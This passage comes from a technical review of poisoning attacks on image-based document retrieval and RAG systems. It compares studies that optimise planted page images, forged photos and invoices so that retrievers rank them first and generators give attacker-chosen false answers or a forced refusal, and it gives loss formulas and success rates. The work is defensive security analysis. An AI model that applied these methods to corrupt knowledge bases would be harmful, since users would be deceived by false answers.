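Mask direct optimisation shrinks the page, adds a white border to restore the original size, and then changes only the pixels in that border. All of the page's content remains, at a slightly smaller size, but a wide border filled with noise is easy to spot. The narrowest border in the study was one pixel wide.

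How much the damage matters depends on the attacker's aim. A seller who wants his phone to come first for "best budget smartphone" needs customers to be able to read the page. Someone who wants to spoil the search results for everyone doesn't need a readable page, although he may still want it to get past anyone who checks new documents. Zhuang and colleagues judged how visible the changes were by inspecting the pages themselves, and didn't test whether ordinary users or a detection program would notice them.

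### Queries the attacker knows

The main test collection, Wiki-SS-NQ, combines about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages with queries from Natural Questions. The researchers attacked ColPali and a later version of DSE, built on a two-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. To find seed pages, they ran all the test queries through DSE, merged the rankings and took the bottom 100 pages, which had almost no chance of ranking highly on their own content.

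In the easiest setting, the attacker knows the exact queries. Zhuang and colleagues picked 10 test queries and had ChatGPT write nine similar ones for each, making ten groups of ten. They optimised every seed page for every group, planted one page at a time and searched with the same ten queries. With *p* at 100%, or with a 20% border, the planted page came first in all 3,000 searches on each of the two retrievers.

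The researchers then reduced the visible damage, using only one seed, Donald Trump's Wikipedia page. A *p* between 0.5% and 1%, or a border of 3%, was still enough to put the page in the top five for every query. ColPali needed smaller changes than DSE. An attacker who knows the queries can therefore keep the page readable and still get it retrieved.

Text retrievers are no safer when the attacker knows the query. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) developed a stronger gradient attack on text and tested it on nine retrievers. For a single known query, it consistently ranked the planted passage first.

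Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that attackers rarely know exactly how users will phrase a query. A more realistic attacker knows the subject and has some sample queries about it. In one of their tests, a single planted passage reached the top ten for more than 65% of unseen queries on its subject. Zhuang and colleagues have no equivalent test for page images. They optimised each page on the same ten queries they later searched with, so their results don't show how well a page aimed at one subject would rank when users word their questions differently.

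### Queries the attacker has not seen

In a broader attack, the attacker tries to get one page retrieved for as many queries as possible. The attacker has about 30,000 training queries, much like an old query log, and plants the page among the 1.2 million. Zhuang and colleagues then searched with 3,610 other queries from the same source. The table shows how often the planted page appeared, averaged over the 100 seeds.

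| | First place | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE, direct | 11.8% | 32.4% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| DSE, noise | 11.4% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| DSE, border | 10.8% | 30.9% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| ColPali, direct | 10.3% | 20.5% | 26.4% | 52.0% |
| ColPali, noise | 2.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 27.9% |
| ColPali, border | 2.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 28.3% |

These rates are high for a single planted page, although one page can push each genuine page down by only one place. With 10 or 100 planted pages, each optimised for a group of similar training queries, every version of the attack succeeded more often on both retrievers.

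The rates were also measured on heavily damaged pages, with *p* at 100% or a 20% border. Small changes that were enough for known queries had little success here. An attacker must therefore choose between a page that looks nearly normal and works for a few known queries, and a visibly damaged one that works for many.

The seed made almost no difference on DSE, where the direct method's top-ten rate had a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points across the 100 seeds. The three versions of the attack also did about equally well.

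On ColPali, direct optimisation succeeded almost three times as often as the other two versions. The border version may have done worse because it can't directly change most of the patches. The noise version's poor result is harder to explain, since adding 10 to a pixel through a noise layer produces the same image as raising the pixel by 10 directly. The way the program limits the noise values may be responsible, but the researchers don't give a reason. If the attack's settings matter this much, a better-tuned attack might push ColPali's rate above 26.4%.

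### Why DSE and ColPali respond differently

Ben-Tov and Sharif's analysis of text retrievers helps explain the results for DSE, because it applies to any retriever with one embedding per document. For *n* queries and a planted page *p*, the average similarity equals the similarity to the average query:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(q_i)\cdot E(p)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(q_i)\right)\cdot E(p)$$

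By this measure, the attacker does best by pointing the page's embedding in the same direction as the average query. If two queries have similar embeddings, such as (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), a page embedding that points midway between them has a similarity of 0.99 to both. If the queries are unrelated, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best compromise has a similarity of only 0.71 to each, and a genuine page with a similarity of 0.8 to one of them would rank above it for that query. An attacker who targets 30,000 varied queries with one page has to make this kind of compromise.

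This would also explain why the choice of seed and method hardly mattered on DSE. All the attacks probably moved the page's embedding to nearly the same point, where more freedom to change pixels helped little.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute ColPali's greater resistance to broad attacks to its more complex retrieval mechanism, but they didn't test this. MaxSim may explain it more specifically. An attacker can match different query words with different patches, so a planted page doesn't need one embedding that fits every query, but it has a limited number of patches to cover them all.

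A page has enough patches to match every word in a small group of queries. Natural Questions queries average 9.2 words, according to Li and colleagues, so ten of them contain about 90 words, many repeated, while ColPali has 1,024 patches per page. The 30,000 training queries, however, contain about 276,000 words, or 270 for each patch. Many of these are common words such as "who" and "when", but a new query may also contain a name the attacker has never seen. The genuine page probably contains that name and so matches it better.

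The evidence for this pattern is uneven. ColPali's greater weakness on known queries appears only when the changes are very small. The test used one seed page and ten groups of queries. The two retrievers also differ in their base models, training data and image resolution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MaxSim.

### Planting the page in another collection

In the hardest setting, the attacker knows neither the queries nor the documents. Zhuang and colleagues optimised pages on the Wikipedia queries and added them unchanged to the ten datasets of the first ViDoRe benchmark. They used one seed page throughout. The table gives success@5 for direct optimisation with 1 or 100 planted pages.

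| Dataset | DSE, 1 page | ColPali, 1 page | DSE, 100 pages | ColPali, 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 69.2% | 20.2% | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 52.8% | 36.6% | 85.2% | 68.8% |
| Government | 7.0% | 5.0% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
| Energy | 6.0% | 12.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Healthcare | 3.0% | 5.0% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
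| ArxivQA (scientific figures) | 2.6% | 6.6% | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| TabFQuAD (French tables) | 2.5% | 15.4% | 27.9% | 39.6% |
| Shift (French reports) | 1.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| TAT-DQA (financial reports) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

With one planted page, the attack on DSE did very well on DocVQA and InfoVQA but never exceeded 7% on the other eight datasets. Its average of 14.8% is misleading because those two datasets raise it, and the median is 3.5%. Planting 100 pages raised the rates considerably, but this is a far larger intrusion than one page in 1.2 million. The government, energy, artificial intelligence, healthcare and Shift datasets have only 1,000 pages each, so the planted pages would make up about one-eleventh of each collection.

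Zhuang and colleagues conclude that ColPali is generally less susceptible than DSE, but these results only partly support that. ColPali was more vulnerable on six of the ten datasets with one planted page, while DSE was more vulnerable on seven with 100 pages. The sets of 10 and 100 planted pages may also be better tailored to attacking DSE, because the researchers used DSE's embeddings to group the training queries for both retrievers.

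The researchers suggest that the attack fails on datasets that are too different from English Wikipedia, such as the French reports in Shift. Language can't be the whole explanation, because one page succeeded against ColPali far more often on TabFQuAD, which is also French, than on TAT-DQA, which is in English.

How well the genuine pages match the question may matter more. People wrote the DocVQA questions while looking at a particular page, so a question can be as vague as asking for the date on a letter. No page matches such a question strongly, so a planted page needs only a modest score to reach the top five. Chang and colleagues found this pattern with text, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't examine it for page images.

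### Whether page images are easier to attack than text

Zhuang and colleagues claim in the abstracts of both the preprint and the final paper that DSE and ColPali are notably more vulnerable than text-only retrievers under equivalent attacks. Neither version includes an experiment to support this comparison, since all the results are for DSE and ColPali. The researchers also don't identify the text results they had in mind.

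The closest match is the HotFlip study by Zhong and colleagues, who also planted a single document and tested it on unseen queries from Natural Questions. They searched 2.7 million passages instead of 1.2 million page images, and counted a success when the planted passage reached the top 20. Zhuang and colleagues don't report a top-20 rate, but it must lie between their top-10 and top-100 rates, which for direct optimisation are 41.9% and 70.0% for DSE, and 26.4% and 52.0% for ColPali.

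Contriever, at 84.2%, was more vulnerable than DSE or ColPali, so the claim isn't true of all text retrievers. The other text retrievers in that study were at 1% or below, which would support the claim, but one of those figures is doubtful. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* reports that the original code gave 48.4%, not 0.5%, on the version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, and suggests that the original paper contains a typing error. The corrected figure would fall within the ranges for both DSE and ColPali.

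Contriever isn't a typical text retriever because it uses dot-product scoring, and Ben-Tov and Sharif also warn against treating it as representative. Newer text retrievers resist these attacks much better. On Natural Questions, Li and colleagues planted ten documents and reached the top 20 for at most 10.6% of queries on every retriever except Contriever. Zhuang and colleagues had a higher success rate against both image retrievers, using a single page and a stricter cut-off. Against ColBERT, the closest text equivalent of ColPali, the success rate with one planted passage was only 0.1%.

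The claim is probably right for broad attacks on most current text retrievers, as long as the text attack is HotFlip, which is fairly weak. Ben-Tov and Sharif's method consistently outperformed earlier ones, although they also found broad sets of queries difficult to attack and had to plant relatively many passages. A 50-token passage also gives the attacker far less to change than a full page image does. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences between the attacks rather than between the retrievers.

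No one has yet fairly compared attacks on page images with attacks on text. A fair test would use a model that can encode both, such as Jina-v4, and give it the same pages in both forms. It would keep the queries, the number of planted documents and the cut-off the same, and use the strongest known attack for each format. Researchers would also need a way to compare how suspicious a noisy image and a garbled passage look to a reader.

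### Later attacks and everyday image processing

Shereen and colleagues later confirmed the result for known queries. They attacked ColPali and CLIP-L, an older model that matches images with text, on a collection of corporate sustainability reports from the second version of ViDoRe. Their targeted white-box attacks put the planted page first every time on both models.

Zhuang and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Shereen and colleagues report that systems using page images were vulnerable to universal attacks in the white-box setting but withstood them in the black-box setting. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that text documents optimised for one retriever almost never worked on another.

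The altered pixels must also survive until the retriever encodes them. A company's software may resize or compress a page before storing it, and Zhuang and colleagues didn't test the effect of this. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) provides some evidence from a related task, in which altered figures led vision-language models to give scientific papers higher review scores. One attack, a many-step gradient method similar to direct optimisation, raised the scores by 12.2 points on average, but by only 8.9 points after the altered figures were resized and JPEG-compressed. Two other attacks also lost about 27% of their effect.

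Changes to a page image might survive ordinary processing too, but the planted page has to outrank genuine ones, so even a modest loss of similarity could push it out of the top results. The figures in that test also didn't go through a full conversion from PDF to page image, as many pages would before entering a knowledge base.

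## One planted page that is retrieved and changes the answer

Zhuang and colleagues measured only where a planted page ranked. In a RAG system, a page can rank first and still do little harm, because the generator may not use it. Shereen and colleagues therefore optimised a single page image so that the retriever returns it and the generator then gives the attacker's answer.

Shereen and colleagues posted three versions of their preprint during 2025 and published the final paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In an earlier version, they attacked one question and brought the planted page to first place on all three retrievers. The final paper reports much lower rates for two of those retrievers on the same collection.

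### Two conditions in one loss

The retrieval condition and the generation condition depend on the same pixels. A change that brings the page closer to a question may also make the generator less likely to give the false answer. The attack combines one loss for each condition into a single number and changes the pixels to reduce it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_G$$

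The two constants λ set how much each condition counts. In an earlier preprint they are 2 for retrieval and 1 for generation. That preprint gives the retrieval loss as:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{q\in Q^+}\bigl(1-S(q,p')\bigr)-\sum_{q\in Q^-}\bigl(1-S(q,p')\bigr)$$

Here *p*′ is the planted page, *S* is its similarity to a question, *Q*⁺ is the set of targeted questions and *Q*⁻ is the set of all other questions. The first sum shrinks as the page gets closer to the targeted questions. The second sum has a minus sign, so the loss also falls when the page moves away from the other questions. This keeps the page out of searches where it would only attract attention.

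Suppose the page has a similarity of 0.8 to one targeted question and 0.3 to one other question. The loss is (1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.3), or −0.5. Raising both similarities by 0.1 leaves the loss at −0.5, so making the page more similar to every question doesn't help the attack. Raising only the similarity to the targeted question by 0.1 lowers the loss to −0.6.

The formula's second sum adds up the terms for the other questions without averaging them, so dozens of them could outweigh a single target. If the researchers' program follows the formula exactly, an attacker who doesn't mind the page being retrieved for other questions might do better by dropping that sum.

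The generation loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\sum_{q\in Q^+\cup Q^-}\text{CE}\bigl(G(q,\,C\cup\{p'\}),\;a^*_q\bigr)$$

The generator *G* receives the question, the planted page and a set *C* of other pages that the attacker picks at random to imitate a real search result. If the system passes only one page to the generator, *C* is empty. CE stands for cross-entropy, which is high when the generator assigns the desired answer *a*\* a low probability. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%.

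*a*\* is the attacker's false answer for a targeted question and the correct answer for any other, so the generator should still answer properly if the page is retrieved by accident. In the universal attack, every question is a target, so the second sum in the retrieval loss disappears. The desired answer is always "I will not reply to you!", which would make the system useless.

To reduce the combined loss, the researchers adapted projected gradient descent, a method that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017. It takes small steps along the gradient, as Zhuang and colleagues' attack does, but also limits the total change. The limit here is 8/255, so a colour value of 200 can end up anywhere from 192 to 208. If a step goes further, the method moves the value back to the edge of that range. In the paper's examples, the altered page is almost indistinguishable from the original.

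### The systems under attack

Shereen and colleagues used two collections from the ViDoRe benchmarks. One has 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and 100 questions, each with a single relevant page. The other has 1,538 pages of corporate sustainability reports and 52 questions, with an average of 2.5 relevant pages per question. The attacker has 80% of the questions and 10% of the pages. The researchers held out the remaining questions, about 20 from the first collection and 11 from the second, to test whether a universal attack works on questions it wasn't optimised for. The planted page starts as an ordinary page that isn't relevant to any question.

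They attacked three retrievers, CLIP-L, GME and ColPali. CLIP-L has 0.4 billion parameters. It was built to match photographs with short descriptions and isn't specialised for documents. GME has 2.2 billion parameters and was trained partly on document pages. Both keep one embedding per image, unlike ColPali. The three generators, SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, are small open models with fewer than four billion parameters.

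The white-box tests assume the attacker has the weights of both the retriever and the generator, while the ranking-only attack needs only the retriever's. Anyone can download all six models, but an outsider would still have to find out which two a company uses.

### One question and one false answer

The first table shows how often the white-box attack's page ranked first. The ranges cover the three generators, which can affect the ranking because the attack optimises each image for both the retriever and the generator.

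| Planted page in first place | One targeted question, AI pages | One targeted question, sustainability reports | All questions, AI pages | All questions, sustainability reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100% | 100% | Over 90% | 71–73% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 100% | 0% | 4–5% |
| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All the rates for a single question are multiples of 20%, which suggests five attempts for each pair of models. The difference between 40% and 60% may therefore be one attempt, and the table is no evidence that GME is easier to attack than ColPali.

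The gap between the two collections is larger. One likely reason is that the questions about artificial intelligence, which come from the first version of ViDoRe, tend to match their pages more closely than the questions about sustainability, which come from the second. Even before the attack, ColPali ranked a relevant page first for only 48% of the sustainability questions. A planted page can outrank genuine pages more easily when they match the questions less closely, as Chang and colleagues found with text.

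To measure the generation condition separately, Shereen and colleagues gave the generator the planted page alone, whether or not the retriever had found it. They then embedded the generator's answer and the attacker's answer with a text model and computed their similarity, which is 1 for identical answers. These are the averages for one targeted question on the sustainability reports:

| Similarity to the false answer | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SmolVLM |
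|---|---|---|---|
| Page optimised for CLIP-L | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Page optimised for ColPali | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Page optimised for GME | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

This test did not use the retriever, so the lower numbers for ColPali must come from the optimisation. With ColPali, the attack always got the planted page ranked first on these reports, but this often weakened the page's effect on the answer. The best attempts still reached 1.00 with two generators and 0.82 with the third, so some pages worked fully while others mostly failed.

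ColPali's scoring may explain the imbalance. MaxSim adds up a similarity score for each token in the question, so a ten-token question can score several points, while cosine similarity never exceeds 1. Unless the program scales the sum down, the retrieval loss will count for far more than the generation loss. Weighting the two losses differently for ColPali might give the attacker better answers, so these averages don't reliably measure how well a ColPali system resists the attack.

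In the earlier preprint, one planted page was retrieved but failed to produce the intended false answer. The researchers optimised one page per retriever to draw the same false answer to five related questions. ColPali returned its page first for all five, but SmolVLM's answers had an average similarity of only 0.10 to the false one. GME returned its page for only three of the five, but with that page SmolVLM gave the false answer exactly. Measuring only success@k would have made the ColPali attack look more dangerous.

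Similarity to a false answer is also an imperfect measure of deception. "Water losses fell to 9.8%" and "Water losses fell to 11.8%" would have similar embeddings, although only one is true. A similarity of 1.00 means that the attack worked, but an answer that scores 0.8 may or may not contain the attacker's main claim.

### One page for every question

The universal attack usually succeeded with CLIP-L but almost never put its page first with ColPali or GME. Its page reached the top five slightly more often, for 5% to 6% of the questions about artificial intelligence with ColPali and 9% to 13% of the questions on the sustainability reports with GME.

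Retrieval was the main obstacle to a universal attack, because the generators were much easier to manipulate than these two retrievers. When Shereen and colleagues gave the generators a universal page optimised for GME on the sustainability reports, the average similarity between their answers and the refusal was between 0.98 and 1.00. These generators would probably refuse to answer if someone found another way to get the page into the top results.

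CLIP-L is a poor model for judging the risk to current systems. Before the attack, it ranked a relevant page first for only 13% of questions on the sustainability reports, so few builders would choose it for documents. Its weakness matches an earlier result on photographs. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) defines a "hub" as an item that is retrieved for many unrelated queries. The researchers optimised one image on 100 random captions, and it ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the most common natural hub in the collection ranked first for only 102. An attacker may therefore need very few sample queries if the retriever has this weakness.

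### The gap between text and image embeddings

Shereen and colleagues suggest that CLIP-L is vulnerable because its text embeddings and image embeddings occupy separate regions, which is called a modality gap. Training brings each image closer to its own description than to other descriptions, but it can still leave the two groups of embeddings apart.

Compass directions can illustrate how this helps an attacker. Suppose all queries point between 80° and 100° and all genuine pages between 0° and 40°. For a query at 100°, the nearest genuine page is at least 60° away, so its cosine similarity is at most 0.5. A planted page at 90° is within 10° of every query and has a similarity of at least 0.98 to all of them. It outranks every genuine page only because it lies in the same region as the queries.

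Now suppose there is no gap. The queries point in all directions, and each has a genuine page within 10° of it. A planted page at 90° can outrank the genuine pages only for queries close to 90°. Moving it closer to other queries would make it lose its top rank for those near 90°.

The evidence for this account is two-dimensional maps of the embeddings of 100 questions and their pages. The maps were made with UMAP, a method designed to keep close neighbours together. On CLIP-L's map, questions and pages form separate clusters, and the successful attack images lie near the questions. On the maps for ColPali and GME, questions and pages are mixed.

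This fits the results, but the maps don't prove that the gap is the cause. UMAP distorts distances, and CLIP-L also differs from the other two models in size, age and training. A stronger test would shift CLIP-L's image embeddings to close the gap and then repeat the attack. The researchers say only that the gap might explain the difference.

### What happens without MaxSim

GME, which uses a single embedding per page, also resisted the universal attack, so MaxSim can't be necessary for that resistance. MaxSim could still contribute to ColPali's resistance, and Shereen and colleagues tested this by replacing it with other scoring methods, both with and without the short text instruction that accompanies the page image.

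| ColPali's score | Universal attack in first place, image and text | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSim (best match for each query token) | 0% | 0% |
| Average match for each query token | 25% | 25% |
| Weighted average that favours good matches | 15% | 5% |
| Cosine similarity of the averaged embeddings | 5% | 5% |

Replacing MaxSim's best match with the average match raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 25%. Shereen and colleagues conclude that MaxSim explains only part of ColPali's robustness, because the attack still failed for most questions.

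The last row weakens the case for MaxSim further. Averaging all the matches between *N*_q query embeddings and *N*_p page embeddings gives:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\langle E_q^{(i)},E_p^{(j)}\rangle = N_q\,\langle\bar{E}_q,\bar{E}_p\rangle$$

The bars mark averages, so the second row's score is the dot product of the two average embeddings, multiplied by the number of query tokens. For any one query, it differs from the last row's score only because it also increases with the norm of the page's average embedding.

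A page's average embedding is longer when its patch embeddings point in similar directions, so an attacker can raise a planted page's score by making its patch embeddings nearly identical.

This is the same weakness that made Contriever so easy to attack, and it may account for most of the rise to 25%. Cosine similarity removes it, and with that score the rate rose only to 5%, or one question out of 20. ColPali was also trained with MaxSim, so any other score probably makes it worse at finding the genuine pages that the planted page has to outrank. On this evidence, MaxSim may offer little protection against universal attacks of this kind.

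### Why another study reached 26.4% with ColPali

Zhuang and colleagues got one planted page into ColPali's top ten for 26.4% of unseen queries, which seems to conflict with the other experiment's rate of zero. The two experiments differ in several ways, and the rates in the table are from their main universal tests.

| | Zhuang and colleagues | Shereen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum change to a colour value | No limit | 8 of 255 levels |
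| Optimisation steps | 3,000 | 500 (earlier preprint) |
| Queries used to optimise | About 30,000 | 80 |
| Collection | 1.2 million Wikipedia pages | 1,000 pages on artificial intelligence |
| Aim | Ranking | Ranking and answer |
| First place on ColPali | 10.3% | 0% |
| Top five on ColPali | 20.5% | 5–6% |

Part of the conflict comes from comparing results at different rank cut-offs. The gap falls from 26 points to about 10 when both are measured at first place, and to about 15 when both are measured over the top five.

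The limit on pixel changes probably explains much of what remains. Zhuang and colleagues needed large, visible changes to succeed on unseen queries, while Shereen and colleagues' attack could change each colour value by only about 3% of the full range. Shereen and colleagues chose this limit (8/255) based on tests on CLIP-L, where it was enough for almost complete success. It may have been too tight for ColPali and GME, but they didn't test a looser limit on those models.

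A comparison of two similar retrievers supports this explanation. GME and the version of DSE that Zhuang and colleagues attacked are both built on Qwen2 vision-language models with about two billion parameters, and both store one embedding per page. Without a pixel limit, the planted page ranked first on DSE for 11.8% of unseen queries. With the limit, it never ranked first on GME in either collection. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

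The attack did better among 1.2 million pages than among 1,000, even though a planted page has far more competitors in the larger collection. How closely the genuine pages match the questions may matter more than the collection's size. In the earlier preprint, ColPali found the right page within its top five for 98% of the questions about artificial intelligence, so a planted page faces strong competition there. The Wikipedia questions are real Google searches and probably match their pages less closely.

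Zhuang and colleagues also tested their Wikipedia-optimised pages on ViDoRe's artificial intelligence collection, which appears to be the one Shereen and colleagues used. One page reached ColPali's top five for 12% of the questions with direct optimisation, 6% with the noise version and 3% with the border version. Shereen and colleagues' rate of 5% to 6% is within that range. Their attack had the benefit of 80 sample questions from the same collection, but was constrained by the pixel limit.

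The generation goal may also have reduced ranking success, since the same small pixel changes had to serve both purposes. Neither study measured this effect. Running the ranking-only attack with the limit of 8/255, and then adding the generation loss, would show how much the limit and the generation loss each contribute. Until then, the results are consistent with ColPali resisting a nearly invisible universal attack but being partly vulnerable when the attacker can ruin the page.

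### Attackers without the models' weights

Shereen and colleagues also tested optimised pages on models other than the ones they were built for. Neither the universal nor the targeted pages worked against a different retriever or generator.

The attacker can improve his chances by optimising one page for several models at once. In the earlier preprint, a page built for CLIP-L, GME and two generators worked almost perfectly on all of them when it targeted a single question. Adding ColPali to the set reduced the page's success on GME. The approach works only if the company's models are among those the attacker chose, so it suits someone who can narrow the options to a few popular downloadable models.

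The other black-box attack needs no gradients. The researchers asked commercial AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to create an image that the retriever would return for a given question and that would lead the generator to a given answer. The resulting images contain readable text. The paper's example prompt also names the document collection, the retriever and the generator, so the attack isn't strictly black-box. The names probably didn't help much, because an AI model can't compute another model's gradients from its name.

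The hardest targeted version of this test used one page for two questions, each with its own false answer:

| Image made by | Retriever | First place | Top five | Similarity to the false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CLIP-L | 40% | 40% | 0.74–0.82 |
| GPT-5 | ColPali | 50% | 100% | 0.71–0.85 |
| GPT-5 | GME | 50% | 60% | 0.73–0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CLIP-L | 50% | 80% | 0.61–0.66 |
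| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ColPali | 50% | 80% | 0.59–0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GME | 50% | 50% | 0.60–0.68 |

A page that comes first for one of its two questions has a rate of 50%. Two separate pages might have done better, but the researchers limited the attacker to one. In their single-question examples, pages from both GPT-5 and Gemini came first on GME, and SmolVLM's answers then had similarities of 0.87 and 0.70 to the false answers.

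These pages apply *PoisonedRAG*'s method to images by printing the user's question next to the false answer. A retriever that reads pages well will match the printed question to the same question from a user, and the generator can read the false answer beside it. The method can therefore work in a knowledge base made only of images, although the earlier preprint argued that it wouldn't because the attacker can't add any text. ColPali's reading ability may be why the GPT-5 pages reached its top five every time but reached CLIP-L's only 40% of the time.

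The method fails as a universal attack because one page cannot fit every question someone might ask. In the earlier preprint, universal images from GPT-4o never reached the top five results on any retriever.

### The more practical attack

For most attackers, a readable false page would be easier than the invisible attack. It requires a good guess at the question and a way to add a page to the knowledge base. Someone could probably make one in a word processor, although Shereen and colleagues tested only images from AI models. The invisible attack also requires both models' weights, a powerful graphics processor and a storage process that leaves the altered pixels intact. The researchers didn't test whether their pages still work after JPEG compression or watermarking.

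The invisible attack has one clear advantage: an employee who checks new documents would see an ordinary page. But a user who opens that page to check a false answer would find nothing on it to support the claim. A careful reviewer could catch a readable false page before it enters the collection, but if it gets through, a user who checks the source would find the false answer printed there.

Larger models could change these results. Shereen and colleagues expect their attacks to work on larger models too, because the models they tested, which had 0.26 to 4 billion parameters, were about equally vulnerable. But many companies use commercial generators that are much larger than those. Li and colleagues also found that larger text retrievers tended to resist gradient attacks better, so what Shereen and colleagues expect may not hold for the retrieval step.

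Text pipelines also face both kinds of attack. *PoisonedRAG* describes the readable kind, but its success rates can't be compared directly with those of Shereen and colleagues, because they didn't run a text pipeline on their pages. The nearest equivalent to the invisible attack is hidden text in a PDF's text layer. An attacker could put the question and the false answer there without access to any model's weights, and with far less effort than optimising a page image.

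## Edited images, forged fields and watermarks that carry false content

An attacker can alter part of an image that people would accept as evidence, rather than create a false page from scratch. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed one detail in a photograph so that it supported a wrong answer. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) made small pixel changes to invoices, and *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) changed the pixels inside a watermark.

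Only the study of photographs tested retrieval. The other two used document pages but handed them straight to the model that reads them.

| | Liang and colleagues | Pintore and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Photographs | Invoice pages | Document pages and photographs with text |
| Retrieval tested | Yes | No | No |
| Model weights needed | None | The whole model | The vision encoder and its connector |
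| Attacker chooses the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person can see the false content | Yes | No | No |

### One changed detail in a photograph

One question in Liang and colleagues' test asks what colour the downspouts are on a pub in Chester. They are red, but the edited photograph shows them as black. The rest of the pub looks the same, so a search for the question should still return the edited photograph. The attacker adds one image per question, controls neither its caption nor any other text stored with it, and has no access to the system's models.

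The questions and original photographs came from WebQA, a dataset of questions about web images. A vision-language model checked whether each edited image supported the false answer and accepted 4,416 of 6,046. The researchers tested 1,260 of these by adding them to collections of up to 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, two standard image datasets.

They tested two search systems. One captioned each image and compared the question with the captions. The other compared embeddings of the question and the images directly, as page-image retrieval does. Both passed only the top-ranked image to the generator, without its caption. The ranges below cover different captioning and embedding models. In the last two rows, they also cover six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

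| Collections of 30,000 photographs | Search on captions | Search on images |
|---|---|---|
| Edited image in first place, COCO | 57.2–79.8% | 66.8–84.1% |
| Edited image in first place, Flickr30k | 67.0–88.0% | 70.9–87.7% |
| First place and false answer, COCO | 40.2–58.9% | 45.6–61.2% |
| First place and false answer, Flickr30k | 47.1–65.4% | 48.1–63.9% |

When the generators received the edited image directly, they gave the false answer 69.8% of the time on average. Multiplying this by the lowest retrieval rate, 57.2%, gives about 40%, which matches the lowest combined rate, so retrieval and deception seem to have been largely independent. In Shereen and colleagues' attack on ColPali, by contrast, the two goals conflicted because both depended on changes to the same pixels.

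The high retrieval rates depend partly on the collections. Few everyday photographs would contain the answer to a question about a particular pub or a coin from 1849, and the paper doesn't mention adding the original photographs to the collections. The edited and original images had very similar embeddings, so the original could easily rank first in a collection with both.

The answer rates also exclude edits that the checking model rejected. In a smaller test that kept every edit, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer for 60.0% of the images, compared with 73.9% for those that passed the check. A real attacker could also discard poor edits, although this would leave fewer questions to attack.

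Colour changes worked best, with an average success rate of 86.9%, while changes to an object's position worked only 53.9% of the time. Edits to signs, labels and printed numbers, which are the closest to a forged figure on a document page, succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

### When the generator already knows the answer

To test whether false images succeed only because the generator has no other information, Liang and colleagues first asked each question without an image. When a generator answered correctly from memory, the edited image still led it to the false answer in 62.4% of cases on average.

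Genuine photographs raised generators' accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%, so generators benefit from relying on images. The attack's success rate was 76.4% on questions chosen to be hard to answer from memory, compared with 63.3% on easy ones. Questions about a company's internal figures are probably more like the hard group.

Passing three images to the generator instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%. The two extra images came from the collection of everyday photographs, so they probably contained nothing that contradicted the false image. A genuine image of the same subject might have helped more.

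### A forged figure on a document page

An attacker could apply the same idea to the water company's report by changing the Northern district's losses from 11.8% to 9.8%. The words that match the question, such as "Northern" and "2024", would stay the same, so the page should rank almost as highly as before. *VeriOrigin* (2026) reports that the altered fields in 100 AI-forged financial documents and forms covered a median of 0.8% of the page. On ColPali's grid, that is about eight of 1,024 patches, although the other patches' embeddings would also change slightly.

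None of the three attack studies tested such a page. If the genuine report is also in the knowledge base, the retriever may return both versions. A forged figure can also conflict with other parts of the same document, such as a total or a chart.

A text pipeline would pass on the false figure too. *Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection* (2023) points out that OCR transcribes edited text as it stands, even if a person can easily see a mismatched font or background. A page image keeps those visual clues, but they help only if a person or a program checks for them.

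People may not find such clues either. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced loan reviewers sets of bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. Without the reviewers' knowledge, AI tools had replaced the applicant's name, address and identification numbers in every file. Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) included a concern that traced back to an edit.

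All 14 concerns involved mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. The reviewers also mentioned odd shading and cropped transactions, but the genuine statements had these too. Nobody raised a concern related to an edit in the 31 files without a mismatch. The mismatches were known flaws in the editing process that the researchers left in, so a more careful forger might be caught less often.

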